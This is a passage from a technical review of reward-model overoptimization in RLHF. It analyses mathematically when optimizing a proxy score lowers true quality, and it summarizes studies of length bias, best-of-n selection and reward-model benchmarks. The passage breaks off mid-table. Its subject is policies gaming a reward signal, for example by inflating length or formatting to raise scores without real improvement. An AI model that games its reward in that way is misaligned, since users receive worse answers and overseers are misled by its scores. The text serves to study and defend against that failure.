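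They mention two other explanations. A more powerful search might find heavy-tailed scores in the open models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. None of their experiments decides among the three explanations. Mathematics can show whether dependence alone could produce the decline, and which kinds of dependence would.

### The condition for true reward to fall

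Let t = 1/β, which measures how hard KL-regularized training optimizes, so that each response's weight is exp(tU). The average true reward of the resulting policy is

E_t[V] = E[V · exp(tU)] / E[exp(tU)],

with the averages on the right taken over the base policy. Differentiating with respect to t gives

dE_t[V]/dt = Cov_t(V, U) = Var_t(V) + Cov_t(V, X).

The subscript t means that the variance and covariances apply to the responses the policy writes at that strength of optimization. True reward therefore keeps rising as long as the better of these responses tend to score higher.

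Independent error always meets this condition. It stays independent of true reward at every t, so the covariance is zero, and the variance of V cannot be negative. True reward falls only if Cov_t(V, X) is less than −Var_t(V). On average, an extra point of true reward must then come with a drop of more than one point in error, so that better responses score lower.

This describes the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, which real training only approximates. It also shows why measuring the covariance on the base policy is not enough, since the relevant covariance is the current policy's and can change as the policy changes.

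### Correlated normal distributions

The simplest kind of dependence is a correlation between two normal variables. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse this case. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance, and let both have mean zero. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, average true reward approaches

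m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, the fraction equals the ratio k from the theory of independent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b and find that true reward grows without limit, whatever the covariance. The correlation between score and true reward among the selected responses still falls to zero, as it does with independent error. They call this outcome benign.

They also find that a negative covariance increases the fraction. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, it is 0.67 for c = 0, 0.86 for c = −0.4 and 0.61 for c = 0.4. It would be a mistake to conclude that negative covariance makes optimization work better. The fraction measures how much of a given score is real, but not how high a score the policy can reach. For KL-regularized training, the rise in true reward per unit of d = √KL is

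√2 · (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c),

which is 1.15 for c = 0, 1.01 for c = −0.4 and 1.31 for c = 0.4. At the same KL divergence, the negative covariance gives the worst responses of the three. Errors that run against quality shrink the differences in score between good and bad responses, which makes the scores less inflated but the ranking less reliable. Errors that run with quality exaggerate real differences and do the opposite.

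The assumption that a exceeds b does a lot of work. A covariance cannot be larger in size than √(ab), which is less than a whenever b is less than a, so a + c has to be positive. If the error varies more than true reward does, c can be lower than −a. Take a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The fraction becomes

(1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25,

so each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true reward. A reward model would have these values if it added two points for each standard deviation of confident tone, and confident tone had a correlation of −0.75 with quality among the policy's responses.

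A developer would probably notice such a reward model before optimizing against it, because its scores correlate at −0.35 with true reward under the base policy and it ranks only 38% of random pairs correctly. Exponential weighting shifts the means of jointly normal variables but not their variances or covariance, so true reward either rises or falls linearly with d. No correlation between these variables can produce the rise followed by a fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

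Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case combines dependence with heavy tails. True reward follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is zero. If a response has true reward v, the chance that its error exceeds x, for any x above 1, is exp(−v(x^p − 1)). Responses with lower true reward therefore tend to have larger errors. Averaged over all responses, the chance of an error above x is x^(−p), a power law.

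If the error had this tail but were independent of true reward, the average true reward of the selected responses would return to 1, the base policy's level. With the dependence, that average goes to zero, the worst possible value. For a high threshold m, the average is about m^(−p), which at a threshold of 100 is 0.0001 if p = 2 and 0.000001 if p = 3. Since a higher p means a lighter tail, Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that lighter tails make true reward fall faster.

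That conclusion depends on measuring optimization by the score threshold. With the lighter tail, fewer responses score above 100, so selecting them is a more extreme selection. The share of responses that score above m is about m^(−p), and their average true reward is also about m^(−p). The top millionth of responses therefore have an average true reward of about one millionth for either value of p. The dependence sends true reward to zero, and the thickness of the tail only changes which score corresponds to a given degree of selection.

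### Errors that average zero but vary in spread

A reward model that overrates and underrates responses equally often at every level of quality can still mislead if its errors are larger at some levels than at others. Kwa and colleagues constructed an example in which the error is unbiased and occurs only near the average true reward. In their figures, the true reward V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise.

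As the score threshold rises, average true reward approaches 1, not zero (the base policy's average) as Kwa and colleagues mistakenly state. Within the band that has large errors, their spread is constant, and a response with V = 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score than one with V = 0. With normal errors, this small advantage becomes decisive at extreme scores. Average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score above 1, falls to 0.32 above a threshold of 4, and is back up to 0.57 at a threshold of 10, which fewer than one response in two million exceeds. Kwa and colleagues are still right that an unbiased, light-tailed error can cap true reward, and can make it fall over the range of selection that anyone would use.

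Gui and colleagues assume that true reward has upper and lower limits, and that the error at each level of true reward is normal with mean zero and a spread that depends on the level. They prove that if one level has a greater spread than all others, best-of-n converges on that level as n grows. If the spread is greatest among poor responses, a large n is worse than picking a response at random.

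The reason is easiest to see in an invented example with two levels of true reward, V. Half of the responses are right (V = 1), with errors of standard deviation 1, and half are wrong (V = 0), with errors of standard deviation 1.5.

| Score | Chance that the response is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 2% |

To score 6, a right response needs an error of 5, which is five standard deviations, while a wrong one needs an error of 6, which is only four of its standard deviations. As the score rises, the wider spread of the wrong response's errors matters more, while the right response's advantage stays at one point. In Gui and colleagues' derivation, the spread's effect on the log-likelihood is proportional to the square of the score, while the reward's effect is proportional only to the score.

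This reward model would look acceptable on a pairwise benchmark, since it ranks a right response above a wrong one 71% of the time. Only about one response in 390 scores above 4, so the problem would appear with a few hundred samples.

Gui and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations. True reward was distributed evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, and the spread of the error changed exponentially by a factor of 7.4 across that range. When the best responses had the widest errors, true reward was still highest at n = 512, the largest n they tried, in all six simulations. When the worst responses had the widest errors, true reward clearly declined in four of the six simulations, and the largest drop was 1.94, more than half of the range. One of the reward models that failed ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

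How far this carries over to real reward models depends on why their errors vary. A judge that sometimes misses flaws has more variable errors on flawed responses than on sound ones, but missing a flaw only raises a response's score to about that of a sound one. If half of the responses are flawed and the judge misses 30% of the flaws, about 77% of the top-scoring responses are sound, and a larger n changes this share little. The collapse that Gui and colleagues describe occurs only if poor responses can outscore all the good ones.

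El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting for higher scores can lower true reward even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward. In their worst case, true reward has no lower limit and the error has a power-law tail that gets thicker as true reward gets worse. Selecting for higher scores then drives average true reward toward minus infinity. A researcher who compared only the mean and variance of the error on good and bad responses would not detect the problem.

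### A worked example with length

Length can produce dependence without any random error. The following example is invented, with round figures chosen to keep the calculation short. Let q be the quality of a response apart from its length, and L its length, measured in standard deviations from the average for the prompt. Under the base policy, both are standard normal and independent of each other. The reward model gives a full point for each standard deviation of length:

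U = q + L.

True reward rises slightly with length at first and then falls:

V = q + 0.2L − 0.3L².

The best length is a third of a standard deviation above average. The error is the difference between the two,

X = 0.8L + 0.3L²,

so length determines it exactly.

The weight exp(tU) is now exp(tq) × exp(tL). For a standard normal variable, such a weight moves the average from 0 to t and leaves the variance at 1. Each of the two shifts contributes t²/2 to the KL divergence, which makes t² in total, so t equals d = √KL. The average of L² becomes d² + 1, where it was 1 before. True reward therefore rises by

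d + 0.2d − 0.3d² = d(1.2 − 0.3d).

The second-to-last column of the table gives the prediction for independent normal error, with the variances of V and X kept at 1.22 and 0.82.

| KL divergence (nats) | Average length (standard deviations above the base policy) | Rise in score | Rise in true reward | Rise predicted for independent error | Correlation of V and X under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
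| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | −0.91 |

True reward peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting level at 16 nats, where the independent model predicts a gain of 4.8. The score rises linearly with d throughout.

Simple correlations measured on the base policy's responses would give no warning of overoptimization. Error and true reward correlate at only −0.02 there, because two effects nearly cancel. Length adds a little to both V and X, which raises the correlation, while the squared term lowers V and raises X by the same amount, which reduces it. Changing the 0.3 to 0.283 would bring the correlation to zero but would only move the peak from 4 nats to 4.5. Score and true reward correlate at 0.77 under the base policy, so the reward model would look good.

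The correlation between V and X changes because the policy moves to lengths where the same reward model makes a different kind of mistake. At the average length, a slightly longer response is a little better than a shorter one, and the reward model overestimates the improvement. At two standard deviations above the average, each further standard deviation of length lowers true reward by 1 and raises q by 1. At this point the covariance of V and X has reached −Var(V), and true reward stops rising.

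At small divergences, the independent model is almost right. It predicts a slope of 1.21 near the start, and the actual slope is 1.20, because the initial slope depends only on the variances and the covariance. An experimenter who stopped well short of one nat could not tell the predicted slope from the actual one.

The formula d(1.2 − 0.3d) has the same form as d(α − βd), which Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. The example has light tails and no noise. The initial slope is 2 for the score and 1.2 for true reward, and the whole gap of 0.8 comes from the reward model's overvaluing of length. Gao and colleagues would attribute that gap to noise. The match is suggestive but does not show that length caused their curves, because the example uses KL-regularized training, for which they fitted no such formula, and many other functions of a feature would also bend the curve downward.

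The decline in true reward depends on the squared term. If V were q + 0.2L, with no penalty on excessive length, true reward would rise by 1.2d indefinitely, even with the reward model still giving five times too much credit for length. A decline requires a feature whose value to the reader falls, relative to the credit it gets, as the policy produces more of it. Length is plausibly such a feature, because readers want more detail only up to a point. In practice, a cap on response length would also stop the process, because average length could not rise past the cap.

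### A feature that has no bearing on quality

A reward model might also reward a feature F that makes no difference to readers, such as a particular opening phrase. Suppose V = q, U = q + F, and F is independent of q under the base policy. Then the error X = F is predictable but independent of V, like the length error in the earlier example of four responses.

Training on this score raises true reward by d. Training on q alone would raise it by √2 · d, about 41% more for the same KL divergence. The gain is smaller because half of the divergence goes into making the feature more common, which does not raise true reward. Random noise with the same variance would reduce the gain by exactly the same amount. True reward never falls, however far the optimization goes.

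Removing the harmful dependence between error and true reward would be enough, even if the error itself remained. Kwa and colleagues have something like this in mind when they suggest building reward models whose errors lie in directions "orthogonal to human preferences".

Such a feature can become harmful in two ways. First, readers may be indifferent to it only in ordinary amounts. A response with two exclamation marks may be as good as one with none, but one with two hundred is not, so a feature that passes a test on the base policy's responses can acquire a squared term later. Second, the feature may be negatively correlated with quality. In the example with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, confident tone need not make a response worse. Selecting for it selects weak responses because they have more of it.

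### Why only score ranks matter to best-of-n

For best-of-n, an identity brings all of these cases together. Let Q(u) be the expected true reward of a response at rank u in the base policy's distribution of scores, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Gui and colleagues, who credit earlier work for the result, write the expected true reward of best-of-n as

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

The factor n · u^(n−1) is again the density of the winner's rank. With 64 samples, the winner has a 47% chance of being in the top 1% of scores. Once the rank is fixed, no property of the reward model can affect the average result except through Q, including the size of its errors, their tails and the features they follow.

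Gui and colleagues also derive what one more sample is worth. A new sample changes the outcome only if it outscores the best one so far, and it then brings whatever change in Q lies between the two ranks. Going from n samples to n + 1 therefore changes expected true reward by

∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the previous best ranks below u and the new sample above it. Each term is positive where Q rises and negative where it falls. If Q rises all the way to the top, best-of-n never gets worse. More generally, the curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than Q has.

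In the length example, the expected true reward of a response with score u is −0.15 + 0.6u − 0.075u². This peaks at a score of 4, and about one response in 430 scores higher. Best-of-n therefore improves until n reaches several hundred, where its gain over a single sample is about 1.3 points. The gain then declines slowly, to about 1.0 at n = 60,000. Expected true reward keeps rising with the score when the score rewards an irrelevant feature that is independent of quality, but it starts to fall at a score of 1.8 when wrong responses have the wider errors.

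Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves best-of-n unchanged. Suppose true reward is normal and the reward model outputs its cube, U = V³. The error V³ − V is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, the combination that is ruinous when the two are independent. Yet best-of-n picks the truly best response every time, since cubing never changes the order. Dependence can thus rescue a heavy-tailed error as well as spoil a light-tailed one. (KL-regularized training gets no such protection, because it uses the size of the scores and not just their order.)

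### Whether tails matter more than dependence

Several of the same researchers give more weight to tails than to dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi state that when true reward and error are both light-tailed, dependence "does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". Gui and colleagues write that the tail "decides whether hacking is possible" and that correlation only determines where it appears. If they are right, a developer who has shown that a reward model's errors are light-tailed can worry less about whether those errors follow length or tone.

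When the error is independent of true reward, there is strong support for the claim that the effect of optimization depends on the shape of the error's distribution. Gui and colleagues prove that increasing n never makes best-of-n worse if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. For any independent error without this property, there is some mix of just two levels of true reward for which a higher score indicates a worse response over part of the score's range. Kwa and colleagues also prove, without assuming independence, that heavy tails make catastrophic Goodhart possible in KL-regularized training.

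But the claim about light tails does not extend to dependent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their version only for jointly normal variables with more variance in true reward than in error, and it fails in the example with a slope of −0.25 once the variance condition is dropped. The claim also fails in the length example, which has light tails and meets the variance condition (1.22 for true reward and 0.82 for error), because V and X are not jointly normal. Gui and colleagues' statement refers to independent error, and their result on unequal spreads shows that best-of-n can end below random selection even when errors are normal at every level of true reward.

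Overoptimization also occurs when rewards are bounded, which makes heavy tails impossible. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small simulated environments with finitely many states and actions, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. They drew two rewards at random from fixed ranges, treated one as the true reward, and blended in the other to make ten increasingly distant proxies. They then optimized each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell.

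They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and both rewards vary linearly across it. Optimization moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it meets a face, then continues along that face.

A made-up example shows how true reward can fall when optimization turns from content to padding. Let a response contain useful content x and padding y, each between 0 and 1, and let its score be 2x + y and its true reward 2x − y. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the score adds two units of content for each unit of padding, so true reward reaches 1.5 when x reaches its maximum of 1. After that, only more padding can raise the score, and it lowers true reward to 1, even though the error, 2y, never exceeds 2.

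The 19.3% figure is weak evidence about language models because it depends on which environments and proxies Karwowski and colleagues sampled. The experiment does show that true reward can decline without noise or extreme values, because the policy can run out of ways to raise the score that also raise true reward.

The disagreement comes partly from considering the tail of the error as a whole, when the result depends on how the tails for good and bad responses compare. Gui and colleagues give an exact condition for responses that are either right or wrong, without assuming that error and true reward are independent. It uses the ratio of the density of scores among right responses to the density among wrong ones. If this ratio grows without limit at the top of the score range, the highest-scoring responses are almost all right. If it approaches 1, they are right no more often than a random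 response, and if it approaches 0, they are almost all wrong. All three outcomes are possible whether both tails are heavy or both are light.

An extreme score is therefore evidence that a response is of the kind with the heaviest tail. If the tails are equally heavy, it is evidence of the kind with the widest spread, and if the spreads are also equal, of the kind with the highest reward. With independent error, all kinds have the same tail and spread, so they differ only in reward. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the error is independent. In Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models, the spread of the highest scores was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. To predict that, the researchers needed to know which of the top-scoring responses were correct.

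## What happens to quality when such a score is optimized

Optimization can raise a reward model's score in two ways without raising quality. The policy can produce more of a feature that the reward model overrates everywhere, such as length, or it can find particular wordings that happen to score too high. To distinguish the two, an experimenter can hold the feature fixed and measure how much of the gain in score remains. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this for length, and most later work on length in RLHF builds on its result.

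### How much of the gain is length

For each of three datasets, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model, then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it. WebGPT contains the human comparisons that Bu and colleagues later used. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by readers' upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under prompts designed to produce one better and one worse reply.

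They sorted the outputs by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average score in each bucket before and after PPO. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bucket, is the part of the gain that does not come from a shift to longer outputs.

| Setting | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Rise in score | Rise at fixed length | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
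| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

In WebGPT and Stack, few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths, so there was little to compare within each bucket. A second run with a KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the remaining shares were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share may be high because its policy's outputs were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

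Each bucket mixes responses to different prompts, which could understate the gain at fixed length if prompts that call for long answers also score higher. But Singhal and colleagues also compared eight responses to the same prompt and found correlations between score and length of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Fein and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of at most 0.30 in their five reward models.

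To check whether quality had also improved, Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 language-model annotators that imitates human preferences. The PPO outputs won 58% of comparisons with the starting policy's outputs on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Quality did not fall by this measure, so the experiment shows that the score overstated the improvement, which is a weaker finding than overoptimization.

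The best evidence that part of the length gain was error comes from attempts to stop it. One attempt rescaled the scores by a running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT, this held the outputs to 128 tokens instead of 230, and the score rose by 0.40 instead of 0.70. Yet annotators chose the shorter outputs 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens had added 0.30 to the score without a detectable gain in quality. On RLCD, however, rescaling cut the outputs from 94 tokens to 82, and annotators chose the shorter ones only 41% of the time.

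Singhal and colleagues also tried strengthening PPO's KL penalty, dropping long outputs from training, and penalizing length. Outputs were still always longer than the starting policy's, and the score was always lower than with standard PPO. The score rose during training only on WebGPT when they dropped long outputs, and only on RLCD when they penalized length.

On Stack, balancing the reward model's training data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often reduced the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data ranked only 52.6% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance.

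To see why the bias was so persistent, they tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, meaning the model had learned almost nothing from them. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer response. This matters for the noise model because optimization selects for large errors, which can follow length even when the small errors look like noise.

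### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where the target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they also sampled eight outputs from the starting policy and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting policy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

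| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that counts tokens did about as well as one trained on tens of thousands of preferences. Training on length must have changed something besides length, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest sample produced longer answers than training did but hardly improved the win rate. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may simply like long answers, but they also suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Consistent with this, removing the penalty lowered the win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed the rate on Stack.

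The result is evidence that the learned rewards contributed little beyond length, and that a policy that learns to write longer responses can also learn to write better ones. People usually treat these claims as conflicting.

### Why training exploits shared features and best-of-n does not need them

At the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, an error tied to an irrelevant feature lowers quality no more than random error of the same variance. This assumes the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A real policy is a network that uses the same parameters for every prompt and has to learn from samples which responses score well.

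Suppose that scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and that each standard deviation of length adds 0.2. Length accounts for only 4% of the variance, but its effect is easy to detect. In a batch with one response to each of 1,024 prompts, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, so an effect of 0.2 is more than six standard errors above zero. Every prompt in the batch pushes the policy in the same direction, and what the policy learns applies to prompts it has never seen. An error tied to one exact wording gives the policy much less to learn from, because it may sample that wording only once, and making the wording more likely helps with only one prompt.

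Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. A lucky wording and a long answer are equally likely to be picked if they score the same. With the hypothetical reward model above, picking the best of 64 samples lengthens responses by about half a standard deviation. Training isn't limited to a shift of that size because the bias compounds as the policy changes, as Zhang and colleagues found for bold and lists.

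On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples added 41 tokens, while PPO on the learned reward added 130. If lengths were normally distributed within a prompt, best-of-n would need well over 100,000 samples to add 130 tokens, even if it selected for length alone. Real lengths are probably skewed, which would lower that figure. On RLCD, however, PPO added fewer tokens than picking the longest of eight.

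Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws the same distinction in a theoretical comparison of training, selection and prompt editing. Training can make a behaviour that was extremely unlikely under the base policy available on every input, while best-of-n only selects from the base policy's samples. Editing a shared prompt also spreads a trick to every input, but is easier to monitor. In one production system Wahi describes, an edit that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

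Best-of-n is also vulnerable to unshared errors in practice. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% label noise, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16, so selection can do harm even when no feature biases the labels.

Training can exploit any error shared across prompts, including one that nobody has thought to measure. A regression on length and formatting would count such an error as noise until the policy started producing responses that trigger it, so an error that looks like noise can still be shared.

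### Training against newer reward models

Length still grows under more recent training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B against a reward model doubled its average answer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The training used GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A modified version that rescales the reward to discourage excess length raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO scored no higher, so its longer answers had no measurable benefit on this benchmark.

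*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports similar results with a different method of length control. Answers became 28.2% to 32.4% shorter and kept 99.4% to 102.0% of the quality gain from ordinary training. This held for a learned reward model and for judges with and without a rubric. These gains are scores from automatic evaluation, but an evaluator biased toward long answers would make the shorter ones look worse.

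Checking the reward model before training may not prevent the problem. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's report on its reasoning model, says that judges which write out a verdict favored longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Evaluating and correcting these judges before training often did not prevent length bias during training. MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began lengthening its outputs to gain reward. This is a developer's account without a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect if training moves the policy to responses that the earlier checks did not cover.

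The strongest contrary result is from *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). Their experiments included two PPO runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, neither with a KL penalty. One used 5,000 competition mathematics problems and a program that checked the final answer. The other used 5,000 chat prompts and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scored responses without a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Base model | Checked answers, mathematics prompts | Reward model, chat prompts |
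|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | – | 62.8 | 77.0 |

The policy improved at mathematics almost as much with the reward model as with checked answers, which should not have happened if the reward model had mainly taught it to write long, well-formatted answers. Yin and colleagues also found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the gain did not come from tidier answer formats. The policy wrote longer answers to open-ended prompts, but length and formatting account for little of its advantage. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for length and markdown narrowed the gap between the two runs only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

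The experiment is a limited test of overoptimization. Qwen3-4B-Base had no training as an assistant, so it had a lot of real quality to gain before any decline, and training stopped after 60 iterations, which may be well short of a peak. The Arena-Hard scores also come from a language-model judge, though the mathematics and code scores do not.

Lamparth and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, and ran GRPO for 600 steps against a reward model from the same Skywork series. Without a length penalty, the Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA and its stated confidence stayed at their starting levels.

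Better training data may explain some of the difference from 2023, but the fact that the data come from Skywork doesn't explain it alone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and the scores of a standard reward model trained on an earlier Skywork preference set. Some of that correlation could come from differences between prompts.

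### Best-of-n on tasks with checkable answers

The broadest evidence that optimization usually helps comes from Gui and colleagues, who tested 65 combinations of task and reward model. The top eighth of responses by score did worse than average in only six of them, all on the Python problems of MBPP+. The table shows how much accuracy each of the six lost between its best n and n = 32.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Loss by n = 32 (percentage points) |
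|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |

Where the best n is 1, every additional sample made the result worse. The last two losses are the least certain, because limiting n produced no statistically significant gain in those cases after correction for multiple tests.

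These reward models ranked programs poorly in general, not just among the top scores. None did much better than chance on ordinary pairs of programs, and Starling-7B scored the incorrect program higher in most pairs. Across all 65 combinations, pairwise accuracy was about as good as a statistic computed from the top scores at predicting where a limit on n would help.

The wrong programs that reached the top eighth were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They more often included a docstring and more often had prose around the code, but were less likely to include examples or assertions. If correctness is the only standard, all wrong programs have the same true reward, so any feature that distinguishes the high-scoring ones is correlated with the reward model's error. This suggests that the errors follow features of the programs rather than random noise, although Gui and colleagues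 stress that these are correlations and do not identify what the reward models respond to.

The errors also depended on which language model wrote the code. The eighth of programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. Selecting programs with any of the other five reward models also raised correctness for some language models' code and lowered it for others'.

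As a stress test, Gui and colleagues ran the same analysis with a scorer that favours longer responses. The eighth of responses it scored highest were correct less often than average on all five tasks, and limiting n gave a reliable improvement on three of them. Length was therefore a bad guide to correctness in these samples, and a learned reward model that mostly followed it would have failed on every task. On four of the five tasks, none of the 13 learned reward models failed.

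This is good evidence that best-of-n does not always harm quality, but it comes from conditions where feature-linked error should matter least. A program or an answer key determines correctness, so padding, flattery and needless bullet points do not affect whether a response is marked correct. A reward model could favour all of these and still pass the test, provided they were unrelated to correctness. The test also used at most 32 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, so errors in the top thousandth of responses would hardly show. For mathematics, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem and tested four reward models on two datasets. With questions and answers in the normal format, none of the eight accuracy curves had a statistically reliable decline.

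### Which benchmarks predict overoptimization

If pairwise accuracy can identify the failures on MBPP+, a good benchmark might let developers detect such failures without optimizing against the reward model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples for 14 reward models and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proxy score and to true accuracy. They measured overoptimization as γ, the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-accuracy curve.

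γ measures how far the score overstates the gain in true reward, whatever the reason. Despite its name, it can be positive even if true reward never falls. For example, with independent normal error and k = 2/3, true reward always rises at two-thirds the rate of the score, and γ is 0.5 if both are in the same units.

Kim and colleagues then compared γ with the reward models' results on 16 benchmark designs. The simplest designs pair one correct solution with one incorrect one. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that each benchmark accounts for, with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy.

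| Source of the incorrect solution | Correct solution written by a person | Correct solution rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma2-27B | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| A randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The top left design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, predicts almost nothing. Its correct solutions are written by humans, skip steps and average 218.9 tokens, while the machine-written ones average 407.1. A reward model can therefore pick the right answer because it is shorter or looks human, without following the mathematics. These cues don't help in best-of-n, where all the candidates come from one policy and look alike. Having GPT-4o write out the human solutions step by step removes much of the difference and makes every design more predictive. The rewriting also changes wording and layout, so the improvement can't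 be attributed to length alone.

Using three correct and three incorrect solutions from randomly chosen models raised r² further, to 0.94. A design like RM-Bench's, with one correct and one incorrect solution each presented in three styles, reached only 0.41. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety among restyled copies. The low figure also suggests that resistance to style is not the main difference between good and bad reward models in mathematics, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' results on checkable tasks.

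A benchmark that predicts best-of-n results well may predict the results of training less well. The strictest scoring rule, which gives credit only if every correct solution outranks every incorrect one, tracked best-of-n results closely but PPO results less closely. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for results after PPO, while another that tracked γ less closely exceeded 0.83 for results after PPO. Kim and colleagues think PPO depends more on a stable signal than on a perfect ranking, and they advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ.

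## Whether averaging or subtracting removes the error

How well each remedy works is evidence about the type of error. Averaging the scores of several reward models should remove most errors that differ at random from one model to the next. It should not remove errors that follow a feature every model overrates, but subtracting the feature's estimated effect from the score might.

### What averaging can remove

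Suppose m reward models each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is 1/m² times the sum of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², which comes to

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging five models with independent errors leaves an error variance of 0.2σ². At ρ = 0.5, five models leave 0.6σ², and the variance never falls below 0.5σ², however many are averaged. The table applies this to normally distributed errors that are independent of quality and have variance 0.5, where true reward has variance 1. The last column shows how much of best-of-n's gain is lost compared with using an error-free score.

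| Reward models | Error variance | Share of a rise in score that is real | Gain lost to error |
|---|---|---|---|
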